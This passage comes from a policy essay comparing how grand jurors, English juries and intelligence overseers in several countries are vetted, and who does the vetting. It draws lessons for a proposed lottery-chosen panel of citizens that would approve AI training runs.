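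No published federal rule appears to require a clearance or background investigation for grand jurors who see classified material. The Chief Justice's exemption does not clearly cover them, because it refers to evidence "in the trial of a case". The main safeguard seems to be prosecutors' control over what they present. An archived policy in the Justice Department's *National Security* required prosecutors to consult the department's specialists before beginning a grand jury investigation under certain national security laws, and again before presenting an indictment. Prosecutors can also have an agent summarise the evidence instead of showing the grand jurors a document.

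At a trial, a judge compares such a summary with the original, and the defence can argue that it leaves out too much. Grand jurors usually have neither protection. The twelve keyholders would be in much the same position if they relied on summaries written by the ministry that wanted their approval, and vetting them would not help them notice what was missing.

Prosecutors may also pass grand jury matters involving foreign intelligence to intelligence and national security officials who need them for their work, under the federal rule reproduced in Open Casebook's *Investigative powers, limits and procedure*. This may be sensible in a spying case, but members of a keyholder panel might hesitate to ask awkward questions if a similar rule let the security service find out what they had asked.

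### When the sheriff checks his own watchdog

California also has civil grand juries, which are closer to oversight bodies. According to the California Grand Jurors' Association, each of the state's 58 counties has one that investigates and reports on local government, including the local jails, which the sheriff usually runs. In Orange County, the sheriff's department investigates the people who apply to join the grand jury.

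Orange County Superior Court's *Become a Grand Juror* describes how the county selects its grand jurors. A committee of judges narrows the applicants to about 90. The sheriff's investigators search their police, court, driving, bankruptcy and credit records, speak to employers, visit applicants at home and interview selected neighbours. They send a written report on each person to the judges, who choose 25 to 30 finalists. A lottery then picks 19 grand jurors from the finalists, so each finalist has at least a 63% chance of a seat.

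Many of the legal requirements are factual, but the Orange County Sheriff's Department's *Prospective Grand Juror Background Investigations* (2023) also lists "sound judgment" and "fair character", which leave room for investigators' opinions. Voice of OC's *Sheriff's Department Helps Vet the Grand Jurors Who Investigate It* (2019) reports that investigators noted whether an applicant's home was "neat and well-kept". The credit search is especially hard to defend. California Courts' *Tips for Using the Sample Questionnaire / Application Form* advises court staff that credit checks are inappropriate for civil grand jurors, because a person's credit has nothing to do with competence to serve.

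Other counties also investigate candidates. In Los Angeles, according to a notice from the City of Rancho Palos Verdes, judges nominate candidates, a first lottery picks 40 of them and 30 alternates, and the sheriff investigates them before a final draw of 23. San Diego's sheriff also did the checks when Voice of OC looked into them. San Bernardino Superior Court's *Prospective Civil Grand Jury Nominee Statement of Qualifications* warns applicants that an unnamed law enforcement agency will look into anything that may bear on their "suitability".

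But a county can check grand jury candidates without using its sheriff. Voice of OC found that court staff searched criminal records in Riverside, and that state officials outside the grand jury's jurisdiction did so in Sacramento. Orange County's own checks were once more independent. In 1994 the court moved them from the district attorney to the US Marshals Service, a federal agency, because civic leaders feared that the district attorney's office could exclude candidates at will. The court later gave the checks to the sheriff, and did not answer when Voice of OC asked why.

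The sheriff's department told its critics that it only gathers facts at the court's request, and that the judges alone choose the grand jurors. That is a fair point, and a keyholder panel would be safer if the security service could only advise. But although the judges interview the applicants themselves, they rely on the sheriff for most of what they know about an applicant's past. The sheriff's reports are also confidential, so outsiders can't see whether critics of the department get less favorable reports.

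Voice of OC drew attention to a 2017 grand jury report that called a scandal over jail informants a "myth". A judge had found that two sheriff's deputies lied in court to hide records about the informants, and an appeal court had upheld the finding six months before the report. The report did not mention the appeal ruling. The grand jury's forewoman said the panel had been neutral, and that the background check was one of many steps and well removed from the final selection.

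There is no evidence that the sheriff's check kept a critic off that grand jury or affected its conclusions. Judges had picked the applicants from volunteers, which could by itself produce a deferential panel. But outsiders would have difficulty telling whether the check was fair.

### Testing a filter with numbers

Statistics can reveal bias in a selection process even when nobody knows how the choices were made. The best-known example comes from Texas, where a judge used to appoint three to five commissioners who chose potential grand jurors at their own discretion. Rodrigo Partida, a Mexican-American convicted by a jury in Hidalgo County, argued that the commissioners had discriminated against Mexican-Americans when choosing potential members of the grand jury that charged him.

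In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court compared a county's population with the people the county had summoned for grand jury service. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the population in the 1970 census, but only 39% of the people summoned over 11 years (339 of 870) had Spanish surnames.

The court then asked how likely this was if the county had chosen people at random. A random draw of 870 people would include, on average, 870 × 0.791, or about 688, Mexican-Americans. The actual number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 12 (the square root of 870 × 0.791 × 0.209, using the binomial distribution). A gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random. The gap in Hidalgo County was 349 people, or about 29 standard deviations. The probability of that happening by chance was less than 1 in 10<sup>140</sup>.

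Once Partida had shown that an identifiable group was substantially under-represented over a significant period, the burden of proof shifted to Texas, which had to explain the gap. The subjectivity of the commissioners' selection method strengthened his case. Texas called the judge who had appointed the commissioners to testify, but not the commissioners themselves, and Partida won by five votes to four.

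The state's lawyer had suggested that differences in education explained the gap. The court recalculated the probability of such a gap arising by chance, counting only people over 25 with some schooling, of whom 65% were Mexican-American. It was still below 1 in 10<sup>50</sup>. Another argument against finding discrimination was that Mexican-Americans held many of the county's elected offices and that three of the five commissioners in Partida's case were Mexican-American. The dissenters gave this considerable weight, but the majority refused to presume that people never discriminate against their own group. By the same reasoning, a vetting agency could not answer a complaint about its treatment of immigrants just by showing that it employed immigrants.

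A keyholder panel could use the same test, with a better baseline than a census, because the organisers would know exactly whom the lottery had picked before vetting and could compare them with those who passed. But twelve people are too few for the test to work quickly. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), the Fourth Circuit refused to focus on a single year's grand jury because under-representation had to be shown over a significant period.

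The table applies the test to the invented country from the discussion of clearance, where 20% of adults have close ties abroad. In the two rows about panels, half of the adults with those ties are still waiting for clearance when the panel has to start. In the last row nobody is waiting, but the check refuses 10% of people with foreign ties and 2% of everyone else.

| People counted | Total | Expected from the group | Actual | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations |
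|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summoned in Hidalgo County over 11 years | 870 | 688 | 339 | 12 | 29 |
| Summoned there over 2½ years | 220 | 174 | 100 | 6 | 12 |
| One panel of twelve | 12 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Seven panels of twelve | 84 | 16.8 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Refusals among 1,000 people checked | 36 | 7.2 | 20 | 2.4 | 5.3 |

With two-year terms, even this large distortion would take about 14 years of panels to reach two standard deviations. The distortion in the last row would take about 300 panels, but it would be obvious from a list of refusals once the agency had checked 1,000 people. A law that created lay keyholders should therefore make the agency publish its refusals and delays by group, since very little could be learned from a list of who eventually served.

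The test can only cover recorded traits, such as surnames, birthplaces and ages. No register lists the people who distrust the security service, so if the service quietly refused them, the panel could still match the population on every recorded trait.

### How a keyholder's job compares

A trial juror decides one case about past events, after two opposing sides have tested the evidence in front of a judge, and her service then ends. A keyholder would make repeated predictions about systems that do not exist yet, and anyone who wanted to bribe or threaten her would have her whole term to do it. These differences are a reason to check keyholders more thoroughly than jurors, or at least to protect them more.

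The voting rules support the opposite conclusion. A federal criminal jury must be unanimous, so one corrupt juror can prevent a conviction, whereas blocking a training run would take four corrupt keyholders out of twelve. American courts can give a single unvetted citizen this much power partly because prosecutors can try the case again. A developer would need a similar right to resubmit a run, perhaps to a new panel.

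Federal grand jurors are a closer match to the keyholders, because they serve for a long time, work in secret and need a fixed number of votes to approve a charge. The Justice Department's *Grand Jury* tells prosecutors to treat them as an independent body that also protects people from unfounded charges. But if grand jurors approve a bad charge, a trial jury can still acquit the defendant. A training run might not be reviewed again after the keyholders approved it, and someone could steal or misuse the resulting model.

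Civil grand jurors in California resemble keyholders in a different way, because they supervise public bodies that may include the one that runs their background checks. They mostly have to rely on publicity, such as a report that embarrasses the Orange County sheriff. Four keyholders could stop a project that the government badly wanted, so the agency that vetted them would have a much stronger motive to influence who became a keyholder.

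## What happened when police and the security service checked juries in England?

In the autumn of 1978, two journalists and a former soldier went on trial in London under the Official Secrets Act. The prosecution had secretly checked the potential jurors. The resulting scandal forced ministers to publish their rules for such checks, and a revised version is still in force.

### The trial of Aubrey, Berry and Campbell

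John Berry had worked on signals intelligence, the interception of communications, in the British Army. In February 1977 he met the journalists Crispin Aubrey and Duncan Campbell at his flat, and police arrested all three after they had talked for about three hours. Much of the detail comes from State Research, a group that investigated policing and the security agencies and openly sided with the defendants. According to its bulletin, the arrests came about because MI5, Britain's domestic security service, was watching a campaign against the deportation of two Americans. Prosecutors first charged the men with passing on or receiving official information, then added charges under a section of the Official Secrets Act that they had almost always kept for spies and that carried sentences of up to 14 years.

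The defence found out about the jury check by luck. In *Subduing the jury*, published in the London Review of Books, the historian E. P. Thompson recounts that a defence barrister, Jeremy Hutchinson, went to the court to see the list of people from whom the twelve jurors would be drawn. A court officer mentioned that the prosecution had privately asked a judge for the list more than two months earlier to look into the people on it.

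After all this checking, the jury's foreman had served in the SAS, an army special forces regiment. He and two other jurors had signed the Official Secrets Act, as people do when their work gives them access to government secrets. The defence objected to the foreman. When a television programme reported the objection in the third week, the judge stopped the trial.

A second trial began under a new judge, Mr Justice Mars-Jones. The defence showed repeatedly that supposedly secret information had already appeared in print. The prosecution dropped all the charges under the spying section, which the judge had called "very oppressive" in a case without espionage. Only three of the original nine charges reached the jury, which convicted all three men. Berry received a six-month suspended sentence. The journalists received conditional discharges, so they faced no punishment unless they offended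 again, but the judge ordered them to pay thousands of pounds in costs.

### What the check looked for

State Research reports that the prosecution had vetted the jury list "for loyalty". Under the rules then in force, officials were to look for political beliefs so extreme that a juror might not try the case fairly. In official secrets cases, they also looked for signs that a juror might not protect evidence heard in closed court. They searched criminal records and the files of Special Branch, the police units that dealt with subversion and terrorism.

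The checks would not have identified the foreman as a problem. The Attorney General, the minister who oversees prosecutions, told Parliament that they "do not and are not designed to reveal their occupations" (Hansard, 1978). Courts had also stopped putting occupations on jury lists in 1973. In theory the rules covered bias in either direction, and the prosecution's barrister was supposed to act on signs of bias against the defence. But Special Branch kept files on people it had some reason to watch, and a soldier with a good record was unlikely to be among them.

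Nobody showed that the foreman would have been unfair, but ties to the state can make a juror unsuitable. The judgment in *Hanif & Anor, R v (No 2)* records a 2011 European ruling that a police officer's presence on the jury in a later drugs case had violated the right to a fair trial.

A keyholder panel would have the same problem if the security service checked members only against its own files. The service might flag a peace campaigner and pass a retired intelligence officer, even though the panel is partly meant to restrain the government. Asking jurors about their past jobs would have revealed the foreman's background without a secret file.

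### The first published rules

Sam Silkin, the Attorney General, published his guidelines in October 1978, during the second trial. Mars-Jones had told reporters not to mention the vetting, and State Research says he regarded the publication as contempt of court.

Silkin had drawn up the guidelines with the Home Secretary and the Director of Public Prosecutions (DPP), the country's senior state prosecutor, after an IRA bombing campaign in 1974. Prosecutors and police chiefs received them in 1975. Thompson complains that Parliament and the legal profession knew nothing about them. Silkin replied, in another Hansard (1978) entry, that he had mentioned the practice in a written parliamentary answer in May 1975. Few defence lawyers can have seen that answer, since Hutchinson still learned of the check by accident.

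Silkin disclosed that officials had vetted juries in 25 cases since 1975. In 14 of them, 12 involving the IRA and two involving official secrets, they had searched Special Branch files as well as criminal records. In the other 11, which concerned murder, armed robbery and international fraud, they had searched only criminal records. These figures alone don't show that vetting was a political weapon, though State Research thought they made it obvious. Nearly half of the cases concerned ordinary serious crime, and a prosecutor might reasonably worry about intimidated or fanatical jurors in an IRA trial.

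The vague wording is more troubling. An MP asked Silkin to define "extreme political beliefs" more precisely, particularly which organisations the phrase covered. Silkin refused, saying that officials considered each case individually. A citizen who belonged to a small radical party therefore could not know whether her membership could keep her off a jury.

### A vetted jury acquits

The next scandal came in 1979, when a group of anarchists faced trial for conspiracy to rob. The prosecution wanted to check the jury list, and the defence asked for the same right and for public money to pay for it. *Juries* (Berlins, 1979) reports that the judge said both sides could make any inquiries the law did not forbid. Berlins agreed that the prosecution should not have an advantage over the defence, but thought it better to let neither side vet jurors. If private detectives questioned a juror's neighbours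 and colleagues, they could damage her reputation even if they found nothing against her, and other people would try harder to avoid jury service.

The detectives were too expensive, so the judge instead ordered the prosecution to give the defence an edited version of what it had found in police records, and somebody leaked this to the press. According to Thompson's London Review of Books essay, more than a fifth of the 93 people on the list had entries in police files. One had paid a £5 fine 14 years earlier for a minor theft at work. Others were in the files because their relatives supposedly associated with criminals, because they had been victims of a crime, or because they had complained about the police.

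The trial judge dismissed everyone on the list and had a new list vetted. The check itself had led to a leak that exposed the private lives of people who were involved only because a court had summoned them. A full clearance file on a keyholder would include her debts and family troubles, which would be far more useful to a blackmailer than a record of old fines.

The jury drawn from the new list acquitted all four defendants in December 1979, after a 61-day trial. Christie (1980), in *British Anarchists Found Not Guilty*, reports that the judge made the jurors return the next day to hear the case of another member of the group, who had pleaded guilty. Christie, an anarchist and comrade of the defendants, concluded that the verdict "has proved that vetting does not work".

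That follows only if vetting was meant to obtain convictions. If it was meant to remove people who could not judge fairly, the acquittal was not a failure. Either way, the acquittal shows that a vetted group of citizens can refuse the state what it wants. Another vetted jury did so in 1985, at the trial of Clive Ponting, a civil servant accused of leaking government documents. According to Scottish Legal News' *Clive Ponting's timely legal legacy*, the judge essentially directed the "security-vetted jury" to convict, but it acquitted him. These cases are reassuring, but they don't show how often vetting changed a verdict elsewhere, and there is no way to find out how the excluded jurors would have voted.

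### The judges disagree

In 1980 the Court of Appeal considered jury checks twice and took very different views. The first case, *Regina v Sheffield Crown Court ex parte Brownlow*, concerned two police officers accused of assault. They wanted to know whether anyone on their jury list had a criminal conviction, and the trial judge ordered the prosecution to tell them. The chief constable challenged the order. The Court of Appeal held that it had no power to review the order, but the judges still gave their opinions of vetting.

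Lord Denning said that a random jury should represent the views of the common man, and that the parties must take jurors "as they come". Lord Justice Shaw thought that using police knowledge to choose jurors would be an abuse, except in very special cases and with the Attorney General's approval. Lord Justice Brandon seriously doubted that jurors should be vetted at all. He added that if the prosecution could vet jurors in some cases, it was hardly just that the defence never could.

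In *Mason*, later that year, the same court approved police checks of jurors' criminal records. Hansard (1980) records Sir Michael Havers, Silkin's successor as Attorney General, explaining the ruling to MPs. He said the police could search for people disqualified from jury service, but not simply to learn what record a juror had. If the search turned up other convictions, the prosecution could use them to keep a juror off. The opinions in *Brownlow* were not needed to decide that case, so *Mason* became the law.

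One MP objected that this flouted the will of Parliament, which had already decided which convictions should disqualify a juror. He had a point, because a police check on eligibility ended up giving the prosecution information it could use to exclude eligible people. A law on keyholders could prevent this by requiring the clerk who searches the records to report only "eligible" or "not eligible" and to keep everything else from the rest of the government.

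The courts later accepted the wider checks as well. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Jury Vetting*, the Court of Appeal held in *McCann* (reported in 1991) that vetting under the Attorney General's guidelines and his use of the power to exclude jurors were both constitutional.

### The Attorney General takes charge

Michael Havers, the Attorney General, revised the guidelines in 1980. The Director of Public Prosecutions or a deputy had previously authorised the checks, but searches of Special Branch files now required the Attorney General's personal approval. He would give it only in terrorism cases, or in national security cases where the court was likely to hear evidence in private. Organised crime cases no longer qualified. He also promised to tell the judge and the defence whenever he authorised a check.

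These rules still depended on the government's restraint. The Lord Chancellor told the House of Lords that the guidelines had "no legal force at all" (Lords Hansard, 1980), and ministers maintained that they needed no statute to check a jury. One MP suggested involving an independent judge when the defence wanted information about jurors. Havers preferred to rely on the DPP, who he said had always been anxious to help the defence.

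The published rules were also incomplete. In February 1986 Havers admitted to Parliament that the guidelines of 1978 and 1980 had described only checks of police files. MI5 had also been checking jurors in official secrets cases, as had always been intended. Hansard (1986) records that Havers regretted the "misleading impression", which he said was accidental. Several ministerial answers to MPs had repeated it.

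Even if Havers was right that nobody had intended to mislead, MPs had debated vetting for more than seven years without knowing that MI5 took part. His own department found the mistake. No outside body had the job of comparing the rules with what officials did, a job that Norway's EOS Committee does for clearances.

### The defence loses its challenges

The prosecution can remove a juror without giving a reason by asking for the juror to "stand by". The defence had a similar right, called the peremptory challenge. Parliament cut the number of jurors each defendant could challenge this way from 20 to seven in 1948 and to three in 1977, then abolished the right in an Act of 1988. The prosecution kept its right, with no limit on the number of jurors.

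Thompson, writing when the abolition was still a proposal, called it a unilateral strike against the defence. The Attorney General's Office's *Jury vetting* (2012) effectively concedes that the imbalance needs justification. It says that because the defence has lost its right, the prosecution should use stand by only under "clearly defined and restrictive criteria", and never to gain a tactical advantage.

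Either side can still challenge a juror "for cause". The objecting side must produce evidence that the juror is unsuitable, for example that she has expressed hostility to one side. The judge decides and can hear the argument in private.

### The procedure today

The 2012 guidelines, read with the CPS guidance, set out the following steps.

1. Court staff automatically check potential jurors' criminal records to find anyone whom the law disqualifies. In the late 1980s this was still an occasional check. Statewatch's *Jury vetting (1)* (1991) gives figures of 1,152 in 1988 and 5,602 in 1989.
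2. A police chief or prosecutor who wants to go further asks the DPP. The case must involve national security and evidence that the court will probably hear in private, or it must be a security or terrorism case in which a juror's extreme beliefs could prevent a fair trial.
3. If the DPP considers a check necessary and proportionate, he or she applies to the Attorney General, who decides personally. The DPP then informs the senior judge for the area.
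4. The police search their own records, and officials may also search MI5's. They may not make general inquiries about a juror, except to confirm the identity of someone about whom the first search has raised serious doubts.
5. The results go to the DPP, who passes them to the Attorney General and decides what the prosecution's barrister needs to know.
6. The Attorney General decides whether to exclude anyone. The information must give "strong reason for believing that a particular juror might be a security risk", might be open to improper approaches, or might let extreme beliefs or outside pressure influence the verdict.
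7. The barrister asks the juror to stand by in open court before she finishes taking the oath. The DPP records what happened and sends a copy to the Attorney General.

Outside these cases, the prosecution may use stand by only for a plainly unsuitable juror, such as someone who cannot read the documents in a complex trial, and only if the defence agrees.

This is a much lighter check than a security clearance. Nobody interviews the juror, asks for her bank statements or visits her neighbours. The standard is also more lenient than Norway's, because an English juror with an empty file stays on the list, whereas a Norwegian official can refuse a clearance if too little is known about someone's past. A country that wanted to vet keyholders without excluding recent immigrants might prefer the English approach, though a foreign agent with no record would also pass.

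The weakness is that the trial judge does not decide whether there is "strong reason", and the juror has no chance to answer. The 1980 rules included a promise to tell the defence about each check. The 2012 text mentions only the letter to the senior judge, although the usual rules on disclosing evidence to the defence apply to the results.

### How often it happens

The Director of Public Prosecutions kept no records of jury checks before September 1975. Hansard's *Jury vetting* lists 4 checks in the last four months of that year, 10 in 1976, 6 in 1977, 8 in 1978, 4 in 1979 and none in the first twelve weeks of 1980. Very few of the later checks would have met the 1980 rules. Officials checked juries in only one national security case with evidence heard in private and two terrorism cases between January 1977 and July 1980, according to another Hansard (1980) answer.

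Checks seem to have become rarer after that. Havers received two requests in the first year of his new rules and granted both, but Hansard (1981) reports that the prosecution's barristers used none of the information. By February 1985, he had authorised checks in five terrorism cases and some national security cases, according to Hansard (1985). The DPP's five reports to him mentioned ten jurors. The prosecution challenged three of them and the defence challenged one.

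There appears to be no recent public count of authorised jury checks, although the DPP has to record each one. In 1980 an MP asked Havers to report to Parliament each year, and Havers said he would consider it. Publishing an annual total would cost almost nothing and would not identify any juror.

### Does the check do its job?

Ministers have defended vetting on two grounds, one of which is secrecy. Havers said in 1986 that when a court had to hear "information of the highest sensitivity" in private, MI5 must be able to check that jurors could be trusted with it. This is a reasonable worry, but he did not cite any juror who had leaked, and American courts show jurors classified evidence without any such check. A search of existing files would catch a juror already known to work for a foreign state, but not one who talked carelessly at home or gave in to threats after the trial began.

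The secrecy argument also depends on how secret the evidence is. In the 1978 case much of it was already in print, so a leak would have done little damage. The prosecution could reduce the risk more easily by being honest about what still needed protecting.

The other ground is extreme bias. Havers argued that some people support or oppose terrorism so violently that they could not try a terrorism case fairly. He gave the example of a potential juror who was the mistress of Michael X, a black activist hanged in the West Indies the week before. Few people would want her on that jury, but questioning could have revealed her personal connection to him without a search for political views.

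Havers's other example came from the anarchists' trial, where the prosecution had stood by an eminent chartered accountant, keeping him off the jury. A police officer, rather than a vetting check, had linked him to the case by recognising his name on a document found with a defendant. The document may have been a list of assassination targets, so the accountant was obviously too close to the case. But the prosecution could not explain this without prejudicing the trial, and the public drew its own conclusions about him until Havers cleared his name in Parliament. A keyholder whom officials rejected without giving reasons could suffer in the same way.

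Voting rules already limit the harm that an extremist can do. English juries can convict or acquit by ten votes to two, so, as Berlins pointed out, it takes three jurors to prevent a just verdict. Suppose that 5% of people were extremists who would vote the same way whatever the evidence. A random jury of twelve would include at least three of them about 2% of the time, and at least four, the number needed to block a training run, about 0.2% of the time.

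According to the guidelines, one fanatic might put improper pressure on the other jurors. That could happen, and the danger would be greater on a panel that sat together for two years. But the panel could remove a member after she bullied others, instead of trying to predict bullying from a police file.

### When one side does the screening

The main objection to English jury vetting is that one party to the case screens the people who will judge it. For example, in an official secrets case the Attorney General had to consent to the prosecution, authorise the check and approve the removal of a juror. The CPS tells prosecutors to send the request for a jury check with the application for consent to prosecute, if possible. And if State Research is right about the surveillance, MI5 had helped to start the 1978 case before anyone checked the jury.

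The government can fairly reply that there is little evidence of abuse. The known numbers since 1980 are small, and a named minister is responsible for each decision. Officials also check everyone on the list, so they can't single out one awkward juror as prosecutors did in New Jersey. Havers told Parliament in 1985 that belonging to a political party, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament or the National Council for Civil Liberties was not a ground for challenging anyone.

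But most of this evidence comes from the government, which gave Parliament an incomplete account of MI5's role until 1986. Instead of using stand by, the prosecution can challenge a juror for cause if it has strong reason to think her dangerous, and show the judge its evidence in private. Stand by lets it remove her without persuading anyone outside the government. A similar power over keyholders would be hard to defend, at least when a ministry was asking them to approve its own training run, because the minister who removed a member could be a colleague of the minister who wanted her vote.

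## Who clears the people who oversee intelligence services?

Members of an intelligence oversight body read a security service's files and report publicly on its mistakes. Somebody has to decide whether to trust them with those files, but the agency best equipped to investigate them is often one they inspect. Norway, Canada, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain each handle this differently.

In all five countries, parliaments or governments pick the overseers, mostly from among politicians, lawyers and other prominent people. None of the five uses a lottery, so these bodies are good evidence on how to vet a watchdog but not on how to vet randomly chosen citizens.

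### Norway's committee

Norway's parliament, the Storting, elects the seven members of the EOS Committee by a vote of the whole house, on the recommendation of its Presidium, the small group of senior politicians who run its business. Members serve terms of up to four years, for a maximum of eight years in total. According to the committee, an ordinary member spends about 20% of a full-time job on the work and the chair about 30%, with support from a permanent secretariat. In 2025 the committee carried out 18 inspections, opened 26 cases on its own initiative and considered 38 complaints.

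Members of the EOS Committee can search the services' computer systems directly, and the services do not learn what they searched for. The committee explains that Parliament has made one exception by limiting members' access to the foreign intelligence service's most sensitive information, such as the identities of its human sources. Even people with the highest clearance therefore do not see everything. Members may criticise a service but may not give it orders, so they cannot stop what it does. A keyholder would probably see far less than they do, but could help to block a project.

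Simple eligibility checks bar sitting members of parliament and anyone who has ever worked in the services from joining the committee.

The rules do not exclude people who once supervised the services as ministers. The EOS Committee lists its chair, Grete Faremo, as a former minister of justice and of defence, and its deputy chair, Kristin Krohn Devold, as a former minister of defence. The previous chair, Astri Aas-Hansen, left in February 2025 to become minister of justice and public security, with responsibility for PST, the domestic security service. This is not very surprising in a small country, and members are subject to Norway's ordinary conflict-of-interest rules. But people in this circle already know one another and the services, which would rarely be true of twelve people picked by lottery.

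Every committee member needs top-level clearance for both Norwegian and NATO secrets. The committee needs five members present to do business, and it has had only six since 30 September 2026, when one left to become a county governor. If two of the six lost their clearances, the committee could not meet.

### How parliament took the decision away from the security authority

When the committee started work in 1996, the law required its members to be cleared for top-secret material but did not specify who would clear them. In practice the security authority, NSM, did it, because only NSM could grant clearance at the highest level under the Security Act of 1998. NSM is also one of the four main services that the committee oversees, so each member needed clearance from an agency whose decisions she would be inspecting.

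In January 2009 the committee asked parliament to change this, in a letter summarised in Stortinget's *Innstilling fra kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen om forslag til lov om endringer* (2009). The committee thought that going through the normal process had almost certainly helped the services to trust its members, but it objected in principle to a service it oversaw deciding whether a member could have a clearance. It proposed that NSM should still investigate the members but that the Presidium should make the decision. The committee had already confirmed with NSM that NATO's rules allowed this. According to Stortinget's *Odelstingsbeslutning nr. 109* (2009), the Odelsting, then a division of the parliament, passed amendments to the oversight law that June.

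Under the changed law, a member whom the Presidium refused could not appeal, and NSM still cleared the secretariat, whose staff investigate cases and draft the reports. In 2009 the committee had no objection in principle to NSM clearing the staff, but by January 2019 it argued that parliament should clear staff as well as members, so that the executive could not influence whom the committee hired. It also wanted members to be able to appeal, which meant that someone below the Presidium had to make the first decision.

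The Presidium agreed, and in the recommendation that produced the current law (Stortinget, 2020), it made the Storting's administration, parliament's own civil servants, the clearance authority for both members and staff. The Presidium now hears the appeals.

The choice followed from the separation of powers. Norway had been merging its clearance authorities, but left out parliament, the courts and the prime minister's office for constitutional reasons. The defence ministry had suggested in 2015 that parliament and its bodies should ideally share one clearance authority. Parliament's administration was the natural candidate because it already cleared its own employees, the staff of the party groups and outside suppliers.

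The national audit office rejected the same arrangement for its staff because they would have needed clearances from parliament's administration, which the office audits. The EOS Committee had complained about this kind of conflict in 2009. The Presidium let the office continue clearing its own staff for the time being, with its governing board hearing appeals. It applied this separation less strictly to the board's members, whom parliament elects and parliament's administration now clears.

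### Why Norway clears the members at all

Members of Norway's parliament, the Storting, can see secrets without a clearance, but the Storting requires its intelligence overseers to have one. In 2018 its foreign affairs and defence committee said that members are entitled to classified information because they are elected under the constitution, and that bodies made up of other people should meet the ordinary requirements. By that reasoning, lay keyholders would need clearances too, since nobody elects them.

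The EOS Committee itself wanted to keep the clearance requirement, for the sake of its legitimacy. The Presidium similarly thought clearances helped the administration trust the auditors inspecting it, who can see more detailed secrets than they pass on to parliament.

Neither body cited a leak that a clearance had prevented or would have prevented. The argument about trust still has some practical force. The EOS Committee has a legal right to open the services' files, so an official who distrusts its members cannot simply withhold them. But if a keyholder panel depended on ministries for information, officials who distrusted its members could give them vague summaries. A clearance might then be useful mainly because it took away the officials' excuse for doing so.

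### What the services can still influence

Parliament now decides whether to clear committee members, but NSM still investigates them. The 2020 amendment dropped a sentence that gave NSM this task only because the ordinary vetting rules now apply to members directly. Parliament's official therefore still relies on a file that NSM compiles, sometimes with PST's help, and the committee oversees both agencies. She can ask more questions, but she would find it hard to notice if PST had left something out or made a minor contact sound sinister.

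People who have been cleared still need authorisation. The committee authorises its own members and staff, except for the chair, whom the Storting authorises. In a few cases, an inspected organisation insisted on also making its own decision about inspectors sent by the committee or the audit office. The Presidium objected that this let the organisation restrict an inspection by turning away the inspector. The law now makes an inspector's authorisation as wide as the committee's right to inspect.

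A keyholder law would need a similar clause. Without one, a ministry could accept all twelve panel members and then bar one of them from the room where it kept the documents.

The appeal is the weakest part of the Norwegian system, because an EOS Committee member who is refused clearance has to appeal to the politicians who recommended her for the job. The committee reviews other people's clearance refusals, but it has no authority over decisions by parliament's administration or the Presidium. This limit is reasonable, because the committee would otherwise be judging cases about its own members.

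That probably helps her. The Presidium has a reason to defend its own choice, and her party would want to know why she had failed. According to the 2009 document, parliament may make informal inquiries before an election, at least with the candidate herself, to be reasonably sure she will get a clearance. A party that learned of a problem at that stage could quietly propose someone else, and the public would never hear of a refusal.

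None of this would protect a citizen picked by lottery. She would have no party behind her, and nobody on the appeal body would have risked their reputation by backing her. Nobody could make informal inquiries about her before the draw, and making them afterward would amount to secret vetting. A panel that copied the Norwegian rules would therefore need a more independent appeal than Norway gives its own overseers.

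### Canada, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain

In Canada, the intelligence service investigates the people who will oversee it, and the government decides whether to clear them. From 1984, the Security Intelligence Review Committee (SIRC) reviewed the work of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The government appointed SIRC's members after consulting the opposition parties, and they swore an oath of secrecy as privy councillors. For most of SIRC's history, members did not need a top-secret clearance, although its Ottawa staff did. Ron Atkey, its chair from 1984 to 1989, told CTV News that he never had one in that post but later needed one to work on a public inquiry (*Arthur Porter affair prompted stricter vetting at federal spy watchdog*).

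After a scandal in 2011 over another chair, Arthur Porter, new members had to pass a check for top-secret clearance, which involves searching CSIS's records, consulting the local police and interviewing friends, neighbours and employers. CSIS sent its assessment to the prime minister's side of government, and the prime minister decided whether to make the appointment.

The government gave several reasons why this did not compromise SIRC. In a parliamentary reply reproduced on openparliament.ca, a minister stressed that CSIS assessed only a candidate's loyalty and reliability and left the appointment decision to others. The prime minister's spokesman added that the agency doing the check did not know which post the candidate was being considered for. Atkey was not worried either, because CSIS could not present false facts and a prime minister who disliked its findings could ignore them.

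However, CSIS would not need to falsify anything if it could choose which true facts to emphasise. Concealing the post would work better for a few former ministers than for lay keyholders, because former ministers might need a clearance for many reasons. If a bus driver, a dentist and ten other people with no connection to government all needed one in the same month, any investigator could guess why.

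The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency replaced SIRC in 2019. Its members must also obtain and keep a clearance, as must the members of parliament and senators on a separate Canadian intelligence committee.

The Dutch review committee (CTIVD) inspects the general intelligence service (AIVD) and its military counterpart. Three senior figures, including the president of the Supreme Court, recommend candidates. The lower house of parliament then nominates three people for each seat, and ministers choose one. The AIVD investigates people for positions of trust throughout the government, apparently including seats on the CTIVD, and the interior minister, who is responsible for the AIVD, decides whether they pass. This gives the overseen service more influence than it has in Norway, but under the ordinary rules, someone who fails can object to the minister and then appeal to an independent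 court.

Germany and Britain do not clear their main parliamentary overseers. The Bundestag elects Germany's Parliamentary Control Panel from its own members, who are exempt from security checks, though their staff are not. GUARDINT's *Oversight framework of intelligence services* counted 13 people in the panel's secretariat in 2016, when it also served the commission that approves some of the country's surveillance. In Britain, the prime minister consults the leader of the opposition and then nominates members of either house to the Intelligence and Security Committee, and parliament votes on the names. The members come under the strictest section of the Official Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for them to disclose anything about intelligence without permission, even if the disclosure does no harm.

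| Body | Who selects | Who investigates | Who decides on clearance | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway: EOS Committee | Parliament | NSM, which can ask PST for information | Parliament's administration | Parliament's Presidium |
| Canada: SIRC after 2011 | Government, after consulting the opposition | CSIS, the overseen service | Prime minister, as part of the appointment | No special procedure announced |
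| Netherlands: CTIVD | Ministers, from parliament's nominees | AIVD, an overseen service | Interior minister | The minister, then the courts |
| Germany: Parliamentary Control Panel | Parliament, from its own members | Nobody | No clearance needed | None needed |
| Britain: Intelligence and Security Committee | Parliament, from the prime minister's nominees | Nobody | No clearance needed | None needed |

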